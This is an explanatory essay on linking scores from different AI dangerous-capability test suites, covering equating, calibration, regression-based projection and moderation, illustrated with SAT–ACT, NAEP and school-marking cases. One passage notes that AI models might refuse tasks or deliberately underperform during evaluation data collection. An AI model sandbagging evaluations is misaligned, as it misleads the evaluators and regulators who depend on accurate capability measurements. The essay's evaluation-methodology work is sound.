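AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions but few models to answer them, whereas tests for people typically have thousands of test takers and far fewer questions. Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with three IRT models and four estimation methods, including traditional maximum likelihood and a neural network, and found that estimates could be unreliable when few AI models were tested. They were also concerned that the abilities of real AI models may be clustered.

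With few models, some tasks have no usable difficulty estimate. Suppose each of 20 models has a 90% chance of solving a task. If their results are independent, there is a 12% chance that all 20 succeed (0.9²⁰). If they all do, the data show only that the task is easy, and any sufficiently low difficulty fits. A task that perfectly separates stronger models from weaker ones causes a similar problem, because its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

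The safety study shows how unstable the results can be. Its researchers split their AI models into two random halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. On AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that estimated discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. Each half had up to 96 AI models, many more than have taken any two dangerous capability suites.

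Adding questions does not make up for having too few models. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), extra questions made estimates of the models' abilities more accurate but did little to improve estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination. The choice of software also affected the results. One widely used program failed on some sets of 2,000 or 5,000 questions, and another, py-irt, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. Batzner and colleagues used py-irt for their IRT analysis of three benchmarks.

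Models also come in families that share training data and methods. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, tested 13 models from four families. About 76% of the variation in ability was between families, even in a statistical model that ignored family membership. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and noted that many were modified or merged versions of a few base models. Treating such entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest families.

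The effect can be large. Suppose the 20 common models in the invented example came from four families of five, and relatives departed from the link between the suites in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.76. The standard formula for clustered samples gives

20 / (1 + 4 × 0.76) ≈ 5

For estimating the difference in difficulty between X and Y, the 20 models would be worth only about five unrelated ones.

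Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated how many common models are needed to link two tests. One example used two versions of a test from the evaluation group METR. The test measures how long a task a model can complete half the time. Seven models had results on both versions. If the revision had changed every result by the same factor, the slope of new results against old would have been 1 on a logarithmic scale. Costa found a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so if one model's old result was twice another's, its new result was about 2.3 times the other's.

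In that example and another with six common models, the data were enough to detect an error of about 25% in the slope, but not a much smaller one. Detecting a 10% error would take roughly 23 to 31 common models. Costa suggests choosing models that cover the whole range of scores and come from several model families.

An error in the slope matters most for the newest models. Suppose the common models average 30% on a new suite, and a new model's ability is 2 units above their average on an old one. The new model should score about 76% on the new suite if the slope is 1, and about 84% if the slope is 1.25. The slope would hardly matter for a model near the group's average, but regulators are usually most concerned about models more capable than any used to build the link.

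### Why "equating" is the wrong word

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) describe a method similar to the Rosetta Stone scale and call its central step "score equating". They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model versions and settings on 148 benchmarks. About 90% of the possible scores were missing. For each benchmark, they fitted a rising curve relating a model's ability to its expected score.

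This step does not meet the requirements for equating. The benchmarks cover different subjects and, as far as anyone knows, differ in reliability. Lin and Lin found conflicts in the reported test conditions for 38 of them. They also give the example of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and the easier MATH-500. Weak models score near zero on AIME and strong models score near 100% on MATH-500, so a score at either limit can correspond to a wide range of scores on the other test.

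Lin and Lin tested whether their scale could predict how models rank on benchmarks they had left out of the fit. In their stricter comparison, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.84 when they used all the available benchmarks and at 0.80 when they used a selection of ten. This is useful, but ranking models well on average does not make their scores interchangeable.

They also gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, to try to stop repeated or similar benchmarks from dominating the scale. When they entered extra copies of a benchmark, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 places under their weights. Equated forms would not have this problem, because the conversion between two forms doesn't depend on which other tests are in the collection.

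The label "equated" could mislead a regulator. If a developer reports that it has equated its suite with the regulator's, a reader who knows the term from psychometrics will accept the converted score as a substitute for a score on the regulator's own suite. If the developer instead reports an estimated position on a general capability scale, the reader is more likely to ask questions, such as which benchmarks went into it and how well it predicts cyber results.

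Most of these scales do not fully reach calibration either, because calibration requires tests of the same construct:

| Scale | Data | Test conditions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone, from Ho and colleagues | Benchmark averages | Partly consistent | General index, below calibration |
| Balance of Benchmarks, from Lin and Lin | Benchmark averages | Set by each developer | General index, below calibration |
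| Overall scale, from CAISI | Individual tasks | Controlled | General index, below calibration |
| Cyber scale, from CAISI | Individual tasks | Controlled | Closest to calibration |

The three general indexes use the mathematics of calibration to summarise performance in several subjects. Their results depend on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted, much as a student's average grade depends on which courses they take. CAISI's cyber scale comes closest to calibration because it covers one domain under controlled conditions, although its results suggest that writing exploits and solving hacking challenges are partly separate skills.

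### What dangerous capability suites would need

Developers could build a common scale without showing each other their tasks if they all ran the same models. Open-weight models are convenient for this because anyone can download the same fixed weights. Each developer would run a fixed panel of, say, 30 such models on its own suite and publish the results for each task, identifying the tasks only by code number. On Costa's figures, 30 models would be about enough to detect a 10% error in the slope, provided they came from many model families.

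But open-weight models are weaker than the leading closed ones. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench against 57% for Mythos Preview. A link based only on open-weight models would be least reliable in the range where the danger is greatest. Evaluators would also have to run some closed models on both suites, probably at a government institute. CAISI has already tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic with some of their safeguards switched off to reduce refusals.

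The panel would also need a common protocol with a large computing budget. CAISI's budget for the hacking challenges was 1 million tokens, with each token a model reads counted as a fraction of a token it writes. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The two budgets count tokens differently, but a scale built at the lower one may well underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

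Each scale should cover a narrow skill. Evaluators could check whether a scale is narrow enough by leaving out one model family at a time and predicting its scores from those of the other families. If the predictions were repeatedly too low for one developer's models on network tasks, network attacks would need a separate scale.

A shared public benchmark could provide another link between test suites. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported on DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI made with the government centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. If every developer ran it under the same protocol, it could link their private chemistry suites. But it would be a poor anchor for virology or cyber suites, and a public test may leak into training data.

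Even a well-made scale does not include a danger threshold. To set one, a regulator would need evidence of uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. In November 2026, the centre asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance for measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). If uplift studies had covered several models on the scale, the regulator could place a new model between one that gave novices little help and one that gave them a lot.

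In the invented example, the typical common model solved 50% of suite X and the new model solved 70%. The new model's odds of solving a task were therefore 2.3 times as high, a gap of about 147 points on CAISI's scale. If X and Y measured the same narrow skill and the common models were varied enough, an evaluator could report: "At this token budget, the new model is about 150 points above the average of the common models. Its odds of solving a given task from either suite are about 2.3 times theirs." The evaluator would add a margin of error that allowed for related models, but would not call the result a score on suite Y.

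## Projection: predicting one score from another

If suites X and Y measure different cyber skills, an evaluator can't equate or calibrate them. But the evaluator can still use projection to estimate what the new model, which scored 70 on X, would score on Y. Projection uses regression to predict Y scores from X scores, which requires data from test takers who took both tests.

In 1992, for example, 8,239 applicants to the US armed forces took both the military's aptitude test and questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the national survey of what pupils know. Researchers wanted to predict how recruits would score in mathematics on the NAEP scale. The National Research Council reports that statistical checks found differences of only about 0.02 standard deviations. But the applicants knew that the NAEP questions wouldn't count towards anything, and if they didn't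 try very hard, the predictions were precise but too low. The same could happen if AI models refuse tasks or deliberately underperform on suite Y while an evaluator is collecting the data.

### The forecast and its error

The regression formula is the linear equating formula with the correlation r added:

predicted y = mean_Y + r × (SD_Y / SD_X) × (x − mean_X)

The 20 common models averaged 50 on X and 30 on Y, with standard deviations of 20 and 15 and a correlation of 0.8. The forecast for the new model is therefore

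30 + 0.8 × (15 / 20) × (70 − 50) = 42

Linear equating gave 45. The forecast is closer to the average because a high score on X partly reflects good luck and skills that only X tests, and neither helps on Y. This is regression to the mean. Holland notes that Francis Galton first observed it in the nineteenth century. The forecast would be 45 if the correlation were 1, and 30 for every model if it were 0.

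The typical error of a forecast is

SD_Y × √(1 − r²) = 15 × √(1 − 0.64) = 9

Suppose the regulator investigates any model that scores 50 or more on Y. The forecast of 42 is 8 points below that, which is less than one typical error. If errors follow a bell curve and the link is known exactly, the new model has a 19% chance of reaching 50. A regulator who will accept no more than a 5% chance would have to investigate every model that scores above about 59 on X.

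Even a correlation of 0.8 only reduces the prediction error from 15 points, the error from guessing the average every time, to 9. If the two suites measured exactly the same skill, the reliabilities assumed earlier (0.96 for X and 0.84 for Y) would still limit their correlation to about 0.90, leaving an error of 6.6 points.

*Module 36 Scaling II* (2025) notes that people often confuse regression with equating, and quotes a textbook that describes linear equating as regressing one form on the other. The difference matters most when the correlation is low. Moses notes that psychometricians have recommended prediction over a concordance in such cases because it is more accurate. At a correlation of 0.5, an equated score would miss a model's real score on Y by 15 points on average, no better than guessing 30 for every model, while regression would miss by 13.

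### Predicting in the other direction

A model that scores 45 on Y is one standard deviation above average. Its predicted score on X is

50 + 0.8 × (20 / 15) × (45 − 30) = 66

Linear equating would give 70. Putting the forecast of 42 back into this formula gives an even lower score, about 63. The two regressions are separate calculations, and each pulls its forecast towards the average, so a regulator can't use a table of predictions from X to Y in reverse.

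| Score on X | Equivalent on Y by linear equating | Predicted score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 45 | 42 |
| 90 | 60 | 54 |

The predicted scores also vary less than real scores on Y, with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 15 = 12 instead of 15. The rest of the variance is forecast error, which has a standard deviation of 9 (12² + 9² = 15²).

A regulator who counted dangerous models by their predicted scores would undercount them. If scores follow a bell curve, about 9% of models would score above 50 on Y, but only about 5% would have predicted scores above 50. Adding up each model's chance of scoring above 50 would give the right total.

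Comparing one model's predicted score with another's real score also risks ranking them in the wrong order. If a second model took Y and scored 44, the new model, with a predicted score of 42, would still have about a 41% chance of scoring above 44 if it took Y.

### Why 20 common models widen the error

The error of 9 points assumes that the evaluator knows the regression line exactly. With only 20 common models, the line itself is uncertain, and more so for models far from the average. The standard formula for the error of a new forecast is

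error × √(1 + 1/n + (x − mean_X)² / ((n − 1) × SD_X²))

Here n is the number of common models. The small sample also raises the estimated basic error from 9 to about 9.2 points. The new model's total error is 9.7 points. Its 95% interval widens from 24–60 to 22–62, and its chance of reaching 50 rises from 19% to 21%. A model with a perfect score on X would have an error of nearly 11 points.

These changes are small, but the formula is valid only if the 20 models are unrelated and the new model resembles them. If the 20 models came from a few families, they would provide only as much information as a much smaller number of unrelated models. The error estimate is also uncertain because, as calculated earlier, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.92. The typical error would be 12.5 points at the low end of that range and 6 points at the high end.

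A regulator should ask for the prediction error in points as well as the correlation, because the correlation depends on how much the models' scores vary. If the evaluator had used only models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 10 on X instead of 20, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to about 0.55, but the regression line and the 9-point error would stay the same. Adding very weak old models would raise the correlation without improving forecasts for new ones.

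### Good predictions for a state, poor ones for pupils

North Carolina tested its pupils more often than NAEP did, and wanted to use its own results to follow their progress against national standards. Williams, Billeaud and colleagues (1995), in *Projecting to the NAEP Scale*, used regression to estimate how the state's eighth-graders would have done in the 1994 national mathematics assessment.

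The data came from 2,824 students in 99 schools, who answered 78 questions from a short form of the state test and two blocks of released NAEP questions. Some students got the NAEP questions first and others the state questions, because order can affect performance. The order did affect performance, and so did tiredness or low motivation among some students.

According to the National Research Council, the link predicted statewide averages and the spread of scores with only modest error. *Projecting to the NAEP scale* (Williams, Rosa and colleagues, 1998) later compared such predictions with the state's actual 1996 results. But the researchers had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Students with the same state score could therefore have different expected scores on the national scale, and the Council considered the link inappropriate for predicting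 individual scores.

Random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of students. A group difference doesn't cancel in the same way, although it does little harm to a statewide average if the mix of groups stays about the same. On suite Y, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be 3 points. If a regulator averaged the forecasts for 25 unrelated models, the random error would fall from 9 points to 1.8, but a 3-point bias shared by all 25 would remain.

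A later study of four states found similar problems. It matched students' state and national scores in eight samples of 1,852 to 2,444 students each. The 95% interval for an individual's predicted score was almost two standard deviations wide, and the links differed noticeably by minority status and school district in every state. The interval for the new AI model is wider, at 40 points, or 2.7 standard deviations.

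The Research Council gives differences in curriculum as one reason links differ, and differences in training data can have the same effect for AI models. If the common models come from developers who train heavily on tasks like those in suite X, forecasts for other developers' models on suite Y will be too low.

### Predicting how long a task a model can complete

Ho and colleagues used projection to make the capability estimates on their Rosetta Stone scale easier to interpret. They used each model's estimate to predict its time horizon, METR's measure of how long people typically need for tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate.

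The researchers took the models for which METR had published time horizons and randomly chose about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They then checked the line on the other 40%. It accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The resulting formula is

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

With time in minutes, the formula predicts a task length of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (capability 1.60) and about 3 hours for GPT-5 (2.65). Because the formula is exponential, small differences in capability produce large differences in predicted task length. The ten most capable models on the scale were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of two in predicted length.

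The combined estimate predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond, a science test, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. On a few benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Verified, R² was negative, meaning the forecasts were worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath did better, at 0.97, but only about ten models had results on both tests. Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are much easier to get with so few models. Another 20 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data.

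The same warning applies to their own figure of 0.85. The combined estimate covered roughly 26 models, so the check relied on about ten. The models also ranged from weak to very strong, which raises R², as explained above. A random split tests whether the line works for models from the same period, and often the same developers, as the models used to fit it. Fitting the line to older models and predicting newer ones would be a harder test and closer to what a regulator needs.

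Ho and colleagues extend the line into the future. If capability keeps growing at the same rate, their formula gives a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this way of interpreting capability scores fairly speculative.

Some abilities can't be forecast before they appear. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A regression on those results would have predicted 0% for every new model, with no apparent error. A few months later, leading closed models began to solve some of the tasks.

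### When developers remove or add hacking skill

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking skill it had deliberately reduced. During training, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

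Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

The drop of 9.5 points understates the effect somewhat, because both scores are close to the maximum. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and the odds of success fell by a factor of about 2.2. If all the tasks were equally difficult, the same change in odds would have lowered a score of 50% to about 31%.

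This kind of training makes predictions from general ability unreliable. An evaluator might fit a regression of hacking scores on general coding scores, using models whose developers had not removed security data. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, so the two versions of K3.1 Pro probably write ordinary software about equally well. The regression would then predict about the same hacking score for both, although their real scores are 9.5 points apart. Adding more ordinary models would not fix this, because their scores don't show the effect of removing security data.

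In this case the forecast would be too cautious, since the released model is less dangerous than its coding ability suggests. A developer that added security tasks would cause the opposite error, and comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, shows how large it could be. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on Moonshot's test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rise from 33.3% to 81% on the hacking test. The two tests have different scales, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who had seen only the coding scores would hardly have expected K3.1 Pro to solve more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3, even after the cuts.

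Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison between versions with and without security data. Regulators could then at least see when a forecast from general ability is likely to fail and in which direction.

### Choosing a test to predict from

Predicting a cyber score from another cyber score is safer, because removing or adding security data should change both. It also tends to be more accurate. CAISI published results for seven models on several benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Scores on Cybench ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%, while scores on MMLU-Pro were all between 85.5% and 90.2%. The following correlations and errors can be calculated from those results:

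| Test used to predict Cybench | Correlation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 0.80 | 10 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 0.74 | 12 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.27 | 16 |

Guessing the average for every model would give an error of about 17 points, so MMLU-Pro is nearly useless as a predictor here. The other cyber test predicts best, but seven models are too few to be sure how the predictors rank. The 95% interval for its correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.97.

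### Who would run the common models

Projection requires less from developers than calibration does. The evaluator needs only each model's total score on both suites, so nobody has to publish the tasks or the results for each one. The suites don't have to share tasks or have the same format. A regression could even predict the result of an expensive exercise, such as a simulated attack on a company's network, from scores on a cheap set of short tasks, if enough models had done both.

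The main obstacle is that each developer keeps its suite and strongest models to itself. As with a common scale, open-weight models alone would not be enough, so a government institute would probably have to hold both suites and run closed and open models on them.

Such testing already happens on a small scale. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, compared models from several developers on public and private tests for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model, and step 28.5 for the best US models. A projection needs this kind of data, but a regression would require many more models, and developers would have to let the institutes use their private suites.

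The institute would also have to update the link regularly. Moses warns that predictions work best for test takers similar to those in the original study and can be unstable for other groups or at later dates. A link between two private suites seems possible for models that resemble ones the institute has already tested. It would be much less trustworthy for the first model of a new generation or one with unusual training, so the institute should run those models on suite Y directly.

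If the 20 common models were reasonably varied and the new model resembled them, an evaluator could report: "We expect a model that scores 70 on suite X to score about 42 on suite Y. The 95% interval is 22 to 62, and the chance of reaching 50 is about 21%. This forecast applies only to models similar to the 20 used to make it, and only to predicting Y from X."

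## Statistical moderation: matching score distributions

Suites X and Y probably measure somewhat different skills, so an evaluator can't equate them. The linear formula still converts the new model's 70 on X to 45 on Y, but this means only that each score is one standard deviation above the 20 common models' average on its own suite. Statistical moderation treats scores as comparable when they have equal standing in a chosen group.

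Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results*, point out that some conversion will always make two score distributions agree almost perfectly in one population, however little each person's two scores have in common. The same conversion will generally not make the distributions agree in another population.

Matching distributions avoids regression's undercounting of dangerous models because converted scores vary as much as real ones. Regression is slightly more accurate for a single model, with a typical error of 9 points, compared with 9.5 for the converted score.

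The amount of evidence for a match depends on who took the tests. In a concordance, the same people took two tests of similar constructs. Matching is harder when schools mark their own pupils' work, because each school has different pupils and tasks. It then requires an outside measure that everyone takes, such as a state examination, to show how much the groups differ in ability. Hanson and colleagues note that some writers use "statistical moderation" only for this second case, while Mislevy used it for both.

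### The SAT and ACT tables

ACT (2018) published the current SAT–ACT tables with the College Board, which runs the SAT, after a redesign of the SAT made the old ones out of date. The data came from nearly 600,000 students in the class of 2017 who took both tests.

According to Moses, researchers in such studies collect the scores of people who took both tests, in either order. They decide which score to use for anyone who took a test more than once, and drop people who took the two tests far apart. For the 2018 tables, they also weighted the data to account for test order and to make the sample more like the whole population of each test, then matched scores with the same percentile rank.

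ACT matches a 25 on its 36-point scale to an SAT score of 1210, and a 31 to 1400. The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* matches scores that have the same rank within a group of students who take both tests at about the same time. The College Board also warns against converting averages. If one student has a 10 on the ACT and another has a 36, their average of 23 corresponds to 1140 on the SAT, but their separate scores convert to 630 and 1590, which average 1110.

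The ACT and SAT are unusually good candidates for a concordance. Dorans (1999), in *Correspondences Between ACT™ and SAT® I Scores*, gives a correlation of 0.92 between the combined scores, so knowing a student's ACT score removes about 60% of the uncertainty about the SAT score. He doubts that a concordance is suitable when the reduction is below 50%, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.87, although he concedes that any cut-off is arbitrary. Suites X and Y fall short because their correlation of 0.8 gives a reduction of only 40%.

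Dorans also compared the tests' content. Both had mathematics sections on similar topics, so he produced a concordance for them. The SAT had no counterpart to the ACT's science section, so he used regression to predict science scores instead.

Even a table built from hundreds of thousands of students depends on which students they are, because mathematics made up half of the combined SAT score but only a quarter of the summed ACT score. Suppose both tests scored every subject from 0 to 100 and averaged the results. A student with 80 in mathematics and 60 in everything else would get 70 on the SAT and 65 on the ACT. A student with 60 in mathematics and 80 in everything else would also get 70 on the SAT, but 75 on the ACT. An SAT score of 70 would therefore correspond to an ACT score of 65 in a group of students like the first and 75 in a group like the second.

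It is unclear how large this problem is today. According to the College Board's *Higher Education Brief* (2024), the 2018 results for subgroups matched those for all students. The differences by sex and ethnic group that Moses reports come from an older version of the SAT, and the two sources may also differ on what counts as a match. Since 2018, ACT has dropped science from its composite score, so mathematics now makes up a third of it. In the example, this would narrow the gap between the two students' ACT scores from 10 points to about 7. ACT believes the 2018 tables will still hold, but plans to check this with the College Board.

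Supporters proposed such tables to avoid excessive testing in schools, but some psychometricians opposed them from the start. Moses recounts that Angoff in 1962 and E. F. Lindquist, a founder of ACT, in 1964 objected to problems in these proposals and to possible misuse of the results. People are still tempted to misuse the results by treating a converted score as a substitute for the test that a student didn't take.

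A test maker that produces a table without the other test's maker invites further objections. The makers of the Classic Learning Test, an admission test aimed at home-schooled and private-school students, published their own concordance with the SAT in 2023. Their table for total scores used 4,375 students, most of whom reported their own SAT scores. Where colleges had records, more than 20% of the reported scores did not match them. The study also did not control how much time passed between the tests. These criticisms come from the College Board, a competitor, but staff at Iowa's Board of Regents also advised against using the table. An AI developer that published a conversion from a rival's suite to its own would face similar doubts, especially if it had chosen the models tested on both suites and run them all itself.

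### Eight reading tests on one scale

The Anchor Test Study of the 1970s linked eight reading tests, which made up almost 90% of those that American states were using. The US Congress wanted to evaluate Title I, a federal programme for schools with many poor children, but schools measured progress with different tests. The study covered reading because it was central to the programme and looked easier to link than other subjects.

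In one phase of the study, researchers set new national norms for one of the tests, the Metropolitan Achievement Test. In the linking phase, pupils took two tests each, in different combinations. The researchers then used linear and equipercentile formulas to put all eight tests on the Metropolitan's scale.

The National Research Council still considered the study a model more than 20 years later. The tests were similar enough to give comparable scores for vocabulary and reading comprehension. The links were reasonably similar for boys and girls, but not for different racial groups. They were accurate for individual pupils but less accurate for schools and districts, which was a problem because the study was meant to evaluate a programme. The tests had changed by the time the results came out, and linking each new test would have required another study.

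California later considered a similar scheme, in which districts would choose from a list of linked tests and schools could earn money for high scores. Many experts doubted that the tests could be linked satisfactorily, partly because they differed more than those of the 1970s. Many people also feared that districts would pick the test that best fitted their curriculum. The state dropped the plan and chose a single test for everyone. AI developers would instead have an incentive to seek low scores, by picking the suite on which their models look least dangerous.

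Attempts to link state tests to NAEP, the national survey, by matching distributions had mixed results. The Research Council describes a study that estimated links for four states from 1990 results and applied them to 1992 results. State averages were off by at most 0.15 standard deviations, but scores near the bottom of the scale were off by about 0.3. Another study found that the links differed between states by 0.18 to 0.6 standard deviations. A link between NAEP and an international survey did better in Minnesota. It predicted the shares of eighth-graders who would reach the international top 10% and top half to within 2 to 5 percentage points.

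### Correcting school marks with a common examination

In parts of England's and Australia's school systems, a pupil's result has depended partly on work that teachers set and mark. Some schools set easier tasks or mark more generously than others. Burton and Linn (1994), in *Comparability Across Assessments*, describe two English methods for correcting for these differences. Both rely on the teacher to rank pupils within a school and on an external examination to compare schools.

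Scaling adjusts the marks a school awards so that they have the same average and standard deviation as its pupils' examination marks. *Statistical moderation of school-based assessment in GCSEs*, which covers England's examinations for 16-year-olds, calls scaling the most commonly used method. Mapping gives the school's top-ranked pupil the highest examination mark in the group, the second-ranked pupil the second-highest mark, and so on, regardless of which pupils earned those marks.

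New South Wales uses a curve instead. The state's education authority, NESA, adjusts the school marks so that their average, highest and, where possible, lowest values match those of the examination marks. NESA's *Assessment moderation* gives an example with six students, and the English methods can be applied to the same marks:

| Student | School mark | Examination mark | Scaling | Mapping | New South Wales |
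|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 | 89 | 92 | 92 |
| B | 78 | 72 | 79 | 80 | 77 |
| C | 75 | 80 | 76 | 72 | 74 |
| D | 58 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| E | 55 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| F | 40 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

Student C did better than B in the examination but stays behind B under every method, because none of them changes the school's ranking. Mapping gives B the 80 that C earned. C keeps the 80 as an examination mark, which counts separately towards the final result.

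Before setting the curve, NESA leaves out students who did much worse in the examination than their schoolwork suggested, perhaps because they were ill. It then applies the curve to their school marks too. Victoria matches the highest score, the median and the quartiles. *Statistical moderation*, from Victoria's curriculum authority (VCAA), advises schools with very few students in a subject to form a joint group with another school.

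Some English proposals left a school's marks unchanged if their average was within a set tolerance of the examination average. This can be unfair near the limit. If the tolerance is 5 points, a school that marks 4 points too generously keeps its whole advantage, while one that marks 6 points too generously loses all 6. Reducing the second school's marks only to the edge of the tolerance would let it keep 5 points it hadn't earned.

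All these methods assume that the examination measures much the same skills as the schoolwork and favours no group of pupils. Burton and Linn report that doubts about similar assumptions led English researchers in 1976 to stop using reference tests to compare examination boards. Opinion then moved towards having experts inspect pupils' work.

Statistics could still help decide which work to inspect. In a study of English vocational colleges, researchers used a short test and students' earlier results to predict how many in each class should get good grades. They flagged classes whose grades were too far from the prediction. With a test of the specific subject, they flagged 9 of 69 classes, and comments from staff and moderators confirmed that grading standards were out of line in 5 of the 9. With a broader test, they flagged 19 of 182 classes, but the comments confirmed only 6.

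AI developers are like schools that set their own tasks. A government institute could run every developer's models on one benchmark and use it as the common examination. The vocational study suggests that a cyber benchmark would be better for this than a test of general ability.

But in correcting for generous marking, moderation could also hide a real increase in danger. Suppose a developer's three models score 60, 70 and 80 on its private suite and 40, 50 and 60 on the common benchmark. Moderation turns the private scores into 40, 50 and 60. The developer then trains the models on a kind of attack that only the private suite covers, and their scores there rise to 75, 85 and 95. The benchmark scores don't change, so the moderated scores are still 40, 50 and 60, even though the models have become more dangerous.

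### Two norm groups, two answers

In the invented example, the same 20 models took both suites, so no outside measure is necessary. The result still depends on which of them the evaluator uses. Suppose ten are proprietary and ten are open-weight:

| Group | Mean and SD on X | Mean and SD on Y | Equivalent of 70 on X | Equivalent of 90 on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 60 and 16.6 | 36 and 16.7 | 46 | 66 |
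| Open-weight models | 40 and 18 | 24 and 10 | 41 | 52 |
| All 20 | 50 and 20 | 30 and 15 | 45 | 60 |

Matching score distributions on the proprietary models converts a 70 on X to 36 + (16.7/16.6) × (70 − 60) = 46. Matching them on the open-weight models converts it to 24 + (10/18) × (70 − 40) = 41. The gap between the two results grows to 14 points for a model that scores 90 on X.

If a regulator investigates models that score the equivalent of 50 or more on Y, its threshold on X would be 74 with the first link and 87 with the second. The choice of group would therefore determine whether it investigates a model that scores 80 on X.

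The difference could be real, for instance if Y includes long attacks that only the best proprietary models can complete, or it could be chance. If the correlation within each group is about 0.8, each equivalent of 70 has a standard error of about 4 points, so ten models per group are too few to tell which. The evaluator should report both links and give more weight to the one from the group the new model resembles.

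### Which models could be the norm

An examination authority can use each year's students as its norm group because there are thousands of them and they usually resemble the previous year's. AI models are few and related, and developers soon replace them. In a norm group of 20 models, each model accounts for 5 percentage points of any percentile rank, and a family of five similar models accounts for 25.

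A norm always based on the latest models would be misleading. If next year's models averaged 70 on X, the new model would fall from about the 84th percentile to the 50th without becoming any less dangerous.

A fixed group of open-weight models would avoid this, but new models will eventually outscore every model in the group. They would then all have the same top percentile rank, and linear conversion would have to extend the line beyond the data.

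Human experts would be a more stable norm, and some developers already publish expert baselines. However, the experts would have to complete both suites, which could take each of them weeks if the tasks are long. They would also soon be too weak a comparison for the models, as they already are on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The best option is probably a panel, labelled with its date, of one or two models from each of many families, including closed models that developers agree to keep available to a government institute. The institute could replace the panel one part at a time and use the remaining models to link the old norm to the new one.

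Without a shared norm group, percentile ranks and standardised scores from different developers don't reach even this level of linking. Suppose one developer standardises its X scores on the ten proprietary models, and another standardises its Y scores on the ten open-weight ones. A model with 77 on X and a model with 34 on Y would both be about one standard deviation above average. But when the scores are linked through all 20 common models, 77 on X corresponds to 50 on Y, 16 points higher than the second model's score. The standardised scores look equal only because the second developer used a weaker group.

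The evaluator could tell the regulator: "Among the 20 common models, a 70 on suite X has the same standing as a 45 on suite Y, because both are one standard deviation above average. The suite Y equivalent of that 70 is 46 among the proprietary models and 41 among the open-weight ones. This compares standing within a group and does not mean that the two scores measure the same skill."

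## Social moderation: experts judge different evidence against one standard

One exercise by OpenAI's experts produced a working attack on a widely used browser but no score. An evaluator can't match that result to a percentile or put it into a regression. Experts can still read the record of the exercise and judge how much a similar model would help an attacker. They can do the same with another developer's results from quite different tasks. Social moderation makes their judgements comparable by having them apply one written standard to all the evidence.

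English schools have long experience with social moderation. In the early 1990s, nine boards set examinations in the same subjects, schools chose the board they preferred, and teachers marked part of their own pupils' work. Two pupils could both get a B in French after taking different papers. Burton and Linn review almost three decades of attempts to make such grades comparable, many of which relied on experts, called moderators, who inspected pupils' work.

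### Writing the standard and training the judges

A panel begins by describing each level in words. For cyber skill, an invented scale might look like this:

| Level | What an attacker could do with the model | Example work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more than with public tools and guides | Solving practice puzzles that have published solutions |
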